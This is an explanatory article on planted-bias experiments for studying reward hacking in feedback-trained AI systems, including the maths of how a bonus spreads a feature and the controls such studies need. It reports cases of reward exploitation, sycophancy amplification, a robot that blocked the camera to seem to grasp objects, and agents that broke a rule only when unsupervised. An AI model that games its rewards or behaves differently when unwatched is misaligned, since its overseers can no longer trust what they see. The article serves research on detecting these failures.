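# Planted-Bias Experiments: Training AI Systems on Feedback with a Known Error

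## What a planted-bias experiment is and how feedback training works

A planted-bias experiment trains an AI system on feedback that contains a deliberate mistake and measures whether the system learns to exploit it. The experimenter chooses the mistake and can describe it exactly. For example, a scoring program might add half a point to every answer in which the system praises its own work. If training on those scores increases self-praise without improving the answers, the system has exploited the mistake.

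The system being trained is called the *policy*, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever produces the responses or actions. The feedback provider, or *rater*, scores or compares those outputs, and can be a person, a short program, or a language model. The *planted bias* is the deliberate error in the feedback.

Most of these experiments are small-scale versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that developers use on real language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the stages that turn a text-predicting model into a usable assistant. Other parts train the model on example answers, or on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF is used for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone, style and helpfulness, so errors in its feedback are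 also hard to spot.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to judge every move, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the contractors' choices and let the agents learn from its predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

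That second network is the *reward model*. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same idea to improve summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general instructions to produce InstructGPT, and its training method became the standard one. The method starts with a model that has already learned from example answers written by people.

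1. Sample outputs. The starting model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. Collect comparisons. Raters mark which response they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model. A copy of the language model, altered to output a single number, learns to give the preferred response the higher number.
4. Optimise the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

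Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, but within one cycle step 4 involves no people, so no rater corrects the reward model's errors during that step. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, and the policy then trained on about 31,000 further prompts that nobody had labeled.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

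$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has about a 62% chance with a gap of 0.5 and about an 88% chance with a gap of 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference in points is used to predict who will win. Training the reward model means choosing parameters that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising $-\log P$ over the recorded pairs.

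The formula only loosely describes real raters. Christiano's team assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better. A more serious limitation is that a label records which response a rater chose but not why. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that if the better responses also share some irrelevant feature, the reward model cannot learn from the comparisons whether raters preferred those responses for their quality or for that feature.

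In step 4 the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler, or KL, divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned.

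The exact solution is known, and it shows why small errors in feedback deserve attention. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ (a value picked for illustration), the optimal policy produces the higher-scored one $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often. Raters preferred that response only 62 times in 100, but the policy almost always produces it instead of the other. The arithmetic is the same when the gap of 0.5 comes from an error. Real training only approximates this solution, but it pushes in this direction.

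Researchers apply the pressure in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them with the reward model and makes small updates that favour high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparison pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy.

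Best-of-n is a convenient first test for a planted bias because its KL divergence from the starting model depends only on $n$, and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. But reaching a large divergence takes a lot of compute. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed roughly 700 hours of GPU time to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, for a divergence of only about 8.4. Experimenters also can't use KL divergence to match runs across methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that PPO moved much further from the starting model in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimisation.

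### Why a failed run does not show its cause

If a policy comes out of training with a bad habit, the raters may have wanted something the developers didn't, or they may have made mistakes. The raters may also have judged well, but the policy may have been optimized beyond the point where the reward model's predictions hold.

Length is a good example. The policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained wrote longer summaries, and people preferred them, though the margin over the human-written summaries shrank by about five points once the researchers controlled for length. Readers may want the fuller coverage, or they may mistake length for quality. The reward model may also have learned to reward length more than its raters did. To test this last possibility, the researchers had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also shortened the text, people preferred the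 improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. So the reward model favoured length more than its raters did. Finding this took new human data and a test designed for one suspected feature, and it doesn't show how much of the raters' own preference for length was a mistake.

Differences in what people want are just as hard to detect in a finished model. In an earlier summarisation project that the same paper discusses, labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon's team responded with detailed instructions and constant contact with labellers, who then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that level of agreement, it is often unclear whether a given label is an error.

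Over-optimisation can cause failures even when every label is right. The reward model learns from a limited set of examples, so a policy optimised hard enough against it will find responses that the reward model overrates. Gao's team measured this by replacing the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose score was the true score by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained much smaller reward models on the labels and then optimised policies against the small models. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gold score rises to a peak at $d = a/2b$ and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising long after that peak.

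Collecting more labels gives diminishing returns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit for an idealised case in which the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, so each doubling of the labels extends the useful budget by only about 0.7. The paper's experiments, which use a 70-billion-parameter model as the annotator, fit the formula closely. Some over-optimisation is therefore possible in any run, with or without a planted bias.

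Ordinary training has no gold score to plot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for systems in which the rater is replaced by a *language-model judge*, a language model prompted to grade outputs against a written rubric. Grades may rise because the answers are improving or because the system is getting better at exploiting the judge. The judge has many biases at once, so researchers can rarely trace an odd habit to one of them. They also don't know when the exploitation started, so they have nothing to check a proposed warning sign against.

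### What changes when the error is known

Wang's team dealt with this by building the reward from two judges. One grades the response in the ordinary way. The other looks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word, and returns $b = 1$ if it finds the feature and $b = 0$ if not. The policy trains on

$$r_{\mathrm{proxy}} = r_{\mathrm{clean}} + \alpha b,$$

with $\alpha$ as the size of the bonus. The *clean reward* is the score an output would get without the planted bias. The *proxy reward* is the score on which the policy actually trains, bias included. Both are on record for every output, and their average difference is exactly $\alpha$ times the *bias rate*, the share of outputs that show the favoured feature. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and self-praise in 40% of the outputs, the proxy reward runs 0.2 above the clean one. If the proxy reward climbs while the clean reward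 stays flat, the planted feature accounts for the whole climb.

*Exploitation* can then be defined strictly as a rise in the bias rate that is caused by training on the biased feedback and raises the proxy reward without raising the clean reward. If self-praise spreads just as fast in a run without the bonus, the bonus did not cause it, so this is not exploitation. If summaries grow longer because longer ones cover the post better, the clean reward also rises, and the change is an improvement.

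Planting a bias doesn't remove all uncertainty about the feedback. In Wang's set-up, the clean reward is still a language model's opinion, and the researchers say that "unbiased" means only that they have added no bonus to it. That model may itself favor long or flattering answers. Because the policy also trains on its grades, a rising clean reward could partly reflect exploitation of an error that nobody planted. Wang's team also ran separate benchmarks, which are a partial check. Gao's gold model has a similar limit, since its scores are correct only by definition. But with a planted bias, researchers know at least one error in the feedback and how much it adds to the reward, which is enough to show whether a particular habit came from that error.

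An experimenter can put the error in any of four places.

1. What the rater sees. The rater applies the right standard to incomplete evidence, such as a single camera view of a room or a log in place of the finished work. This makes it a *limited-observation supervisor*, and the policy can raise its reward by managing what comes into view.
2. How the rater judges. Here the rater has everything it needs and scores it badly. It may be a *scripted rater*, a program that labels outputs from a known reward function with mistakes built in, or a language-model judge with an added preference like Wang's. Mistakes can also be random: Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of their pairs to imitate disagreement among people.
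3. The preference data. Every label can be correct while the collection as a whole teaches the wrong lesson. Hahm and colleagues built a starting model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", so that any rater who chose the better answer usually chose the word as well.
4. What the trained model believes about its grader. In *synthetic document finetuning*, the experimenter trains the model on generated texts that look like ordinary pretraining data and state a chosen claim as fact, say that graders favour answers ending in a proverb. The feedback itself can stay as it was. "Belief" here means that the claim shows up in what the model answers and does.

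Where the error is planted affects what a result can mean. A rater with a restricted view, unlike one with a flawed scoring rule, gives the model an incentive to hide things. An error in the preference data tests whether the reward model can separate two correlated features. Of the four, only a planted belief can test whether the model will exploit a *held-out bias*, one that it has read about but that training has never rewarded.

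Wherever the error is, the experiments address two questions. The first is whether the policy learns to exploit it. It may not, because a policy that never produces the favoured feature never receives the bonus. Wang's team found no exploitation in two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset they tried. Whether exploitation appears depends on how often the starting model already shows the feature, how much extra reward the error gives, and how strongly the policy is optimised. The experimenter can vary all three.

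The other question is whether the same would happen with human raters (*external validity*). A planted rule applies every time, whereas a person may start marking down self-praise after the fiftieth example, or make errors that no experimenter thought to plant. The obvious check is to run people alongside the simulation, which researchers have done since the method began. Christiano and colleagues compared their contractors with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and Hahm's team had people repeat the labelling that a language model had done. The result still depends on which people take part. Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT is aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and the researchers themselves, and any comparison with "human raters" is limited in the same way.

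## Choosing the error, its strength, the controls and the measures

A short formula connects the starting bias rate, the size of the bonus and the strength of optimisation. An experimenter can use it before training to rule out designs that could not produce a visible effect. The choice of feature comes first, because the starting rate depends on it.

### Picking a feature that pays

A good feature is one that a simple program can detect and that the task doesn't call for. Wang and colleagues used four: particular words, blessing phrases, explicit self-praise and a fixed output structure. A language-model judge awarded the bonus, but the researchers used separate pattern-matching rules to determine when exploitation began. This helps because the policy trains against the judge and may learn to trigger the bonus without showing the feature.

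The feature also has to raise the proxy reward, which an experimenter can check without training anything. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) tested this with two hand-written policies for an agent that clears dirt from a small grid. The "honest" policy carried every piece of dirt to a bin, and the "exploiter" only concealed the dirt it stood on. Over 20 random layouts, the exploiter averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0.0, while the honest policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

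So the proxy reward can't distinguish cleaning up dirt from hiding it. But hiding gets almost no extra reward, so a policy that learned to hide dirt in this grid would probably do so because hiding is easier to learn. To test whether a policy follows an incentive, the experimenter needs an exploit that gets clearly more reward than doing the task as intended.

### How far a bonus can move the starting rate

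Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The penalised objective from the previous section is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no policy beats the solution given there, the starting distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. With the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is

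$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. After substituting this into the objective, the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = p$, so $p$ is the single best policy. If the network can't represent $p$ exactly, training on this objective searches for the policy with the smallest divergence from $p$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

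Now add the planted bonus, so that $r = r_{\mathrm{clean}} + \alpha b$, with $b = 1$ for responses that show the feature. Let $\rho$ be the starting bias rate and $\rho'$ the rate at the optimum. Summing $p$ separately over the responses with and without the feature gives

$$\frac{\rho'}{1-\rho'} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times e^{\alpha/\beta} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r_{\mathrm{clean}}/\beta}$ over the starting policy's responses with the feature, and $m_0$ is the same average over its responses without it. If the feature is unrelated to quality, $m_1 = m_0$ and the bonus multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{\alpha/\beta}$.

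With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is again about 148. A starting rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which the multiplier raises to about 16.5 to 1, or a rate of 94%. A starting rate of 1% rises to about 60%, but a starting rate of 0.01% rises only to about 1.5%. The table gives the optimal bias rate for three bonuses, all with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Starting rate | Bonus 0.3 | Bonus 0.5 | Bonus 1.0 |
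|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 69% |

For a feature unrelated to quality, the bias rate depends only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the bonus $\alpha$. If an experimenter reports a bonus of 0.5 without the value of $\beta$, readers can't tell how strong the planted bias is.

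The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the average starting rate is not enough to predict the optimal rate. If the policy starts out showing the feature in a tenth of its responses to every prompt, the optimal rate is 94%. If it always shows the feature on one prompt in ten and never on the other nine, the rate stays at 10%, because training has no variation to act on within any prompt. Measuring the starting rate therefore requires many samples on each prompt.

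*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) is a good model for setting and measuring starting rates. It studies language-model judges that accept certain strings as correct answers to mathematics problems. The researchers chose 14 families of such strings and fine-tuned the starting model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the strings. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of this data, and the shares rotated over three seeds so that every family had each share once. This separates the effect of a string's frequency from the effect of the string itself. One drawback is that all 14 families compete within each run, so one family's success can crowd out another.

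Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems to see how often the model produced each family. These 4,000 responses were enough to measure a rate of 1% well. A feature with a rate of 0.01% would appear 0.4 times on average, so a sample this size can't distinguish it from one the model never produces.

Some developers train in rounds and reset the reference policy to the latest policy after each one, a common practice that changes the multiplier. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds have the same optimum as a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Two rounds with a multiplier of 148 therefore have the same optimum as one with a multiplier of about 22,000, which takes a feature from 0.01% to 69%. In the paper's experiments, the learned reward followed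 this equivalence, but the true reward was higher with resets than with a smaller $\beta$.

Others drop the penalty altogether. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models recommends this. With $\beta = 0$, every policy that produces only top-scoring responses is equally good, whether it produces one such response or thousands. The formula no longer gives a single bias rate, so the experimenter has to describe the strength of optimisation in other ways, such as the number of steps and the measured KL divergence.

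The formula also predicts real training runs poorly. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted preference data that favoured a marked kind of response whenever a document in the prompt carried a trigger. On two datasets, the reward model's tilt towards the marked response was 0.48 and 0.53, but the trained policy's was only about 0.08 and 0.12. Real training can also overshoot the formula's prediction. Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the optimum, a small $\beta$ tends to push it towards a few high-scoring responses, and if those share the feature, the bias rate will be close to 100%. The formula is most useful for ruling out designs such as a bonus of 0.3 on a feature that appears once in 10,000 responses.

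### The ceiling for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n selection can only return a response that the starting model has drawn, so the bias rate can't exceed the chance that at least one of the $n$ draws shows the feature. That chance is $1 - (1-\rho)^n$, where $\rho$ is the starting rate. With $\rho = 20\%$ and $n = 16$, the limit is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. The bias rate reaches this limit only if the bonus is large enough that any response with the feature beats any response without it.

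The 97% also holds only if every prompt has the same starting rate, and any variation between prompts lowers it. Hahm and colleagues trained their starting model to use the keyword "AI" mainly on prompts that contained a trigger phrase. The model used the keyword in 42.4% of responses to those prompts and 11.8% of responses to the others. Best-of-16 raised the overall rate from 20% to 60%.

Best-of-n is a weak test for rare features because it can't multiply a feature's rate by more than $n$. Best-of-16 can lift a 1% feature to at most 15%, whereas the penalised optimum in the example above is 60%. If a feature starts at 0.01%, best-of-16 will leave it below 0.2% however large the bonus is.

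### How the feature relates to quality

The ratio $m_1/m_0$ in the odds formula accounts for the effect of quality. Suppose responses with the feature are worse by 0.3 on the clean reward, and otherwise vary in the same way as the rest. A bonus of 0.5 then gives a net advantage of only 0.2, so the multiplier falls from 148 to about 7, and training raises a starting rate of 10% to 45% instead of 94%. If the loss in quality exceeds the bonus, training makes the feature rarer.

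The ratio can also push the other way, and then the feature spreads with no bonus at all. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general condition. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any feature. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one), the change in the bias rate at the optimum is

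$$\rho' - \rho = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(b,\; e^{r/\beta}\right).$$

The covariance is positive when the starting policy's responses with the feature tend to have a higher $e^{r/\beta}$ than those without it. Optimisation then makes the feature more common, whether or not the raters like it. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and the starting model opens its accurate answers with "Certainly" more often than its inaccurate ones. Answers with "Certainly" then get higher rewards on average, so the word becomes more common. The keyword also became more common when Hahm's team selected responses with outside reward models, even though those models preferred text without it.

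When optimisation is weak, the feature spreads if responses that show it have a higher average reward than responses that don't. Under strong optimisation the highest-scoring responses dominate, and they can reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small constructed case. To put it in numbers, suppose every response with the feature earns 1, while 90% of the others earn 0 and 10% earn 3, for an average of 0.3. If the feature starts at a rate of 20%, weak optimisation ($\beta = 2$) raises it to 23%. Stronger optimisation ($\beta = 0.5$) favours the rare responses that earn 3, and the feature falls to 4%. An experimenter who tests one strength of optimisation could therefore wrongly predict the direction of the change at another.

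A similar problem arises in preference data, where counting how often the feature wins its comparisons is not enough to predict the learned reward. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, the gap in average reward between responses with and without the feature equals the average *log-odds* that the response with the feature wins, taken over pairs in which only one response has it. A few pairs that the feature almost always loses can therefore outweigh many that it usually wins. Suppose nine in ten responses with the feature beat the alternative 70% of the time, and the tenth wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Responses with the feature then win 63% of their comparisons but have a lower average learned reward than the alternatives.

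Shapira's team tested the condition on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The team then ran best-of-$n$ separately on these prompts and on the rest. As $n$ increased, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second.

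The gap was in the predicted direction, but it may not measure agreement alone. The researchers used one system prompt to produce the agreeing responses and another to produce the corrections, so the two sets may also differ in tone. They did not control for length or strength of sentiment either.

The theory also gives the smallest penalty on the feature that would keep its rate from rising. For a planted bonus on a feature unrelated to quality, this penalty is exactly $\alpha$, which cancels the bonus. Shapira's team did not test the penalty in training.

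Someone planting a bias can usefully estimate the covariance twice from the starting policy's samples, once with the bonus and once without. If it is already positive under the clean reward, the feature will tend to spread in any run, and a bonus will only speed it up. Wang's results suggest that the effect on when exploitation begins can be large. The researchers used an odds ratio to compare how common each feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses over the first 60 training steps. Self-praise on an instruction-following dataset had a ratio of 0.53, meaning that it was more common in unsuccessful responses, and exploitation began at step 478. Polite closings on a health dataset had a ratio of 1.02, and exploitation began at step 68. The pattern had an exception, as exploitation began at step 116 in the run with the highest ratio, 1.09. There were only six runs, and their starting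 rates differed, so some of the delay may be due to features being rare at the start.

Results are easiest to interpret when the planted error rewards a feature unrelated to quality. If the feature is positively correlated with quality, the clean reward rises along with it, and under the strict definition of exploitation the experimenter can't attribute the rise to the planted error without more controls.

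### Difficulty and the size of the bonus

The odds formula assumes that a policy can make a response more likely without having to learn how to write it, but small models sometimes do have to learn. Wang's team prompted their 4-billion-parameter policy for each feature 300 times. It used the required words every time and praised itself in 95% of attempts, but it produced the fixed structure in only 66%. The structure also spread more slowly in training. Within 100 steps of the start of exploitation, the other features had gained at least 40 percentage points, and the structure had not. Prompting for the feature before training takes little compute and helps distinguish a policy that can't exploit a bias from one that can but doesn't.

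A bigger bonus helps a policy find an easy feature sooner but does little for a hard one. On the health dataset, Wang's favoured phrase reached 20% of high-scoring responses at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5 and at step 80 with 1.0. With the same bonuses, the fixed structure reached that level at steps 171, 171 and 169.

Two reference points help in choosing the size of the bonus, though no single size is correct. The first is the spread of the clean reward. A bonus larger than the gap between a good and a bad answer will make the policy neglect the task, and the experiment will then show little more than that reinforcement learning works. The second is the size of the error that the experiment is supposed to imitate. If matched pairs show that a real judge adds 0.1 for self-praise, a planted bonus of 0.5 is a stress test, and the experimenter should add an arm at 0.1.

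### The controls

Each of these controls removes one alternative explanation.

1. An arm with no planted bias. This run has the same starting model, prompts and number of steps, with $\alpha = 0$. It rules out the possibility that the feature, or any change in ability, would have appeared anyway. On Wang's health benchmark the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained with a bonus for a favoured phrase scored 44.4, which looks like progress until one sees that training without the bonus gave 47.4. *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a study of simulated robots, used a cheaper version in which each agent trains on the true reward for a million steps and on a biased reward after that. The first stage supplies the baseline, but a change in the second could also come from longer training.

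2. A separately tracked clean score. Logging it for every output rules out the possibility that a rising proxy reward reflects better answers. The clean score needs a check of its own. Two of Wang's authors graded responses from 24 evaluation steps by hand and differed from the clean judge by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average absolute error can't show whether the judge leans in one direction, though, and a consistent lean is the kind of error that a policy can exploit.

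3. Matched pairs that differ only in the feature. They rule out the possibility that the rater is responding to something that merely accompanies it. Hahm's team wrote pairs of similar responses to 1,000 prompts, one with the word "AI" and one without, and the reward model scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of cases. Matched pairs do not replace the covariance estimate. They measure the rater's taste for the feature alone, while the covariance also includes whatever the starting policy bundles with it. Experiments on a model's beliefs about its grader need a further contrast, between models that hold different beliefs.

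4. A check that the rater has the planted bias and no other. The experimenter runs matched pairs for the planted feature, which should show a gap of about $\alpha$, and then for features nobody planted, such as length or a confident tone, which should show almost none. Hahm and colleagues tested the model that labelled their data in this way, and it preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of cases. They took this as proof that it had no keyword bias, but a neutral labeller would choose each version about half the time. The tilt ran against the effect they were looking for, so it doesn't undermine their result, though it could hide a weaker one elsewhere. The check should use the exact wording that the policy produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a judge's error rate on a single string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for its family.

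5. Several seeds. They rule out luck, which matters because a rare feature spreads only after the policy happens to sample it. Hahm's team ran PPO with two seeds, and *Stable but Wrong* used five. If exploitation takes off in half of all runs, two seeds will both miss it a quarter of the time and five seeds will all miss it about 3% of the time.

6. An evaluator that does not share the bias. If the same model supplies the training reward and the final grade, a policy that has learned to please it will look good on both. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three judges from different developers only for evaluation and counted a criterion as met only when all three agreed. Each judge agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. The three may still share some preferences, and the paper treats the panel as a stronger reference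 and not as the truth. A unanimous panel is also stricter than a single judge, so some gap between the two will exist before training, and the experimenter should report how the gap changes.

### The measures

The experimenter should measure the bias rate on prompts that the policy has not trained on. The estimate of exploitation is the rise in this rate in the biased arm minus the rise in the arm with no planted bias:

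$$E = \left(\rho_{\mathrm{end}} - \rho_{\mathrm{start}}\right)_{\mathrm{biased}} - \left(\rho_{\mathrm{end}} - \rho_{\mathrm{start}}\right)_{\mathrm{unbiased}}.$$

A positive $E$ counts as exploitation under the strict definition only if the proxy reward is also higher than in the unbiased arm and the clean reward is not.

The *reward gap* is the average proxy reward minus the average clean reward. With a fixed bonus, it is the bias rate multiplied by $\alpha$, so it adds no information beyond the bias rate. It does add information when the size of the error can vary between outputs, as with a rater who sees only part of the task.

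The *onset* is the training step at which exploitation begins. Because judging this by eye from a noisy curve is unreliable, Wang's team smoothed the reward gap and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature over five steps, then recorded the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and shares of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest results as its range. For self-praise on the instruction-following dataset, the range was 478 to 492. For the fixed structure it was 301 to 443, so reporting a single onset step for that run would make a gradual change look sudden.

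In Wang's set-up, a response counts as high-scoring if its proxy reward is at least 0.99. With a bonus of 0.5, a response that shows the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while any other response needs 0.99. This definition over-represents the feature among high-scoring responses, so its share there should not be used as the bias rate over all outputs. The bias rate that corresponds to a given gap threshold in the rule also depends on the bonus. A gap of 0.10 corresponds to a bias rate of 33% when $\alpha = 0.3$ and of 10% when $\alpha = 1.0$, so comparing onsets across bonuses requires thresholds expressed as a fraction of $\alpha$.

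### Reading a null result

When the bias rate doesn't rise, the simplest explanation is that the policy rarely or never received the bonus. If the starting rate is 0.01% and a run samples 30,000 responses, the feature will appear about three times before any learning, which may be too few to change the policy. Wang's team offered this explanation for the two combinations in which they saw no exploitation. Experimenters can test it by repeating the run from a starting model fine-tuned to show the feature more often, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. If exploitation then appears, the policy didn't exploit the bias in the first run because it hadn't found it.

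Too little optimisation gives the same flat curve, and the KL divergence can reveal it. Moving a feature from 10% to 94% of responses requires a divergence from the starting model of at least about 2, even if nothing else changes. A run that ended at 0.5 could not have produced that shift, however large the bonus. A best-of-16 test that finds nothing is even weaker evidence when the feature is rare, because often none of the 16 responses contains it.

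A null result is informative when the starting policy showed the feature often enough to be rewarded for it, the rater demonstrably gave the bonus, and the run moved far enough from the starting model for the feature to spread. In that case, something about the training or the task kept the policy from exploiting the error. The result still covers only that model, feature and optimisation strength, and it is uncertain when there are few seeds. If five seeds all show no exploitation, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with exploitation emerging in as many as 45% of runs.

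## Supervisors that see only part of the task

The best-known case of a policy exploiting a supervisor's restricted view came from an experiment with no planted error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using the judgments of people watching video clips. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

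The human raters were fooled because the camera angle gave them little sense of depth. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They did not report how often the robot fooled the raters or give a score for real grasps, so the case shows only that a policy can exploit a restricted view. A program that reads the true score, like the one the researchers used as a comparison on other tasks, does not rely on a camera view.

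*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement-learning agents, includes one with a deliberate gap in supervision. In it, an agent walks to a goal and can take a shortcut across a forbidden tile. A supervisor punishes the agent for crossing the tile, but is present in only half of the episodes. A separate score, which the agent never receives, penalises every crossing. The researchers tested two learning algorithms, and both went around the tile when the supervisor was present and cut across it when the supervisor was absent.

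The agent could see whether the supervisor was present. Without that signal, it would have had to act the same way in every episode, and a large enough punishment in half of them would have kept it off the tile. The result therefore depends on both the gap in supervision and the agent's ability to detect it.

The judge in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from either six or four pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% with four. Two agents that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

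The judge saw the same number of pixels as before, but two opposing agents now chose them. A single agent trying to mislead the judge could have chosen pixels that fit a different digit. Ordinary feedback training is closer to this single-agent case than to the debate, because no opponent reveals what the policy leaves out. The agents chose their pixels by searching against a fixed judge, so the experiment tests how well a judge with a partial view does when an agent tries to mislead it, but not what a policy would learn from that judge's feedback.

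### How the rater fills in what it cannot see

Whether a restricted view does harm depends on what the rater assumes about the hidden part. Lang, Foote and colleagues built a theory of RLHF on this idea in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and $G(s)$ its true value to the user, which corresponds to the clean reward. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. Different attempts can leave the same log, so the rater needs a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, the probability that $s'$ is what happened, given the observation $o$. The rater values an attempt at its average true value under that belief:

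$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

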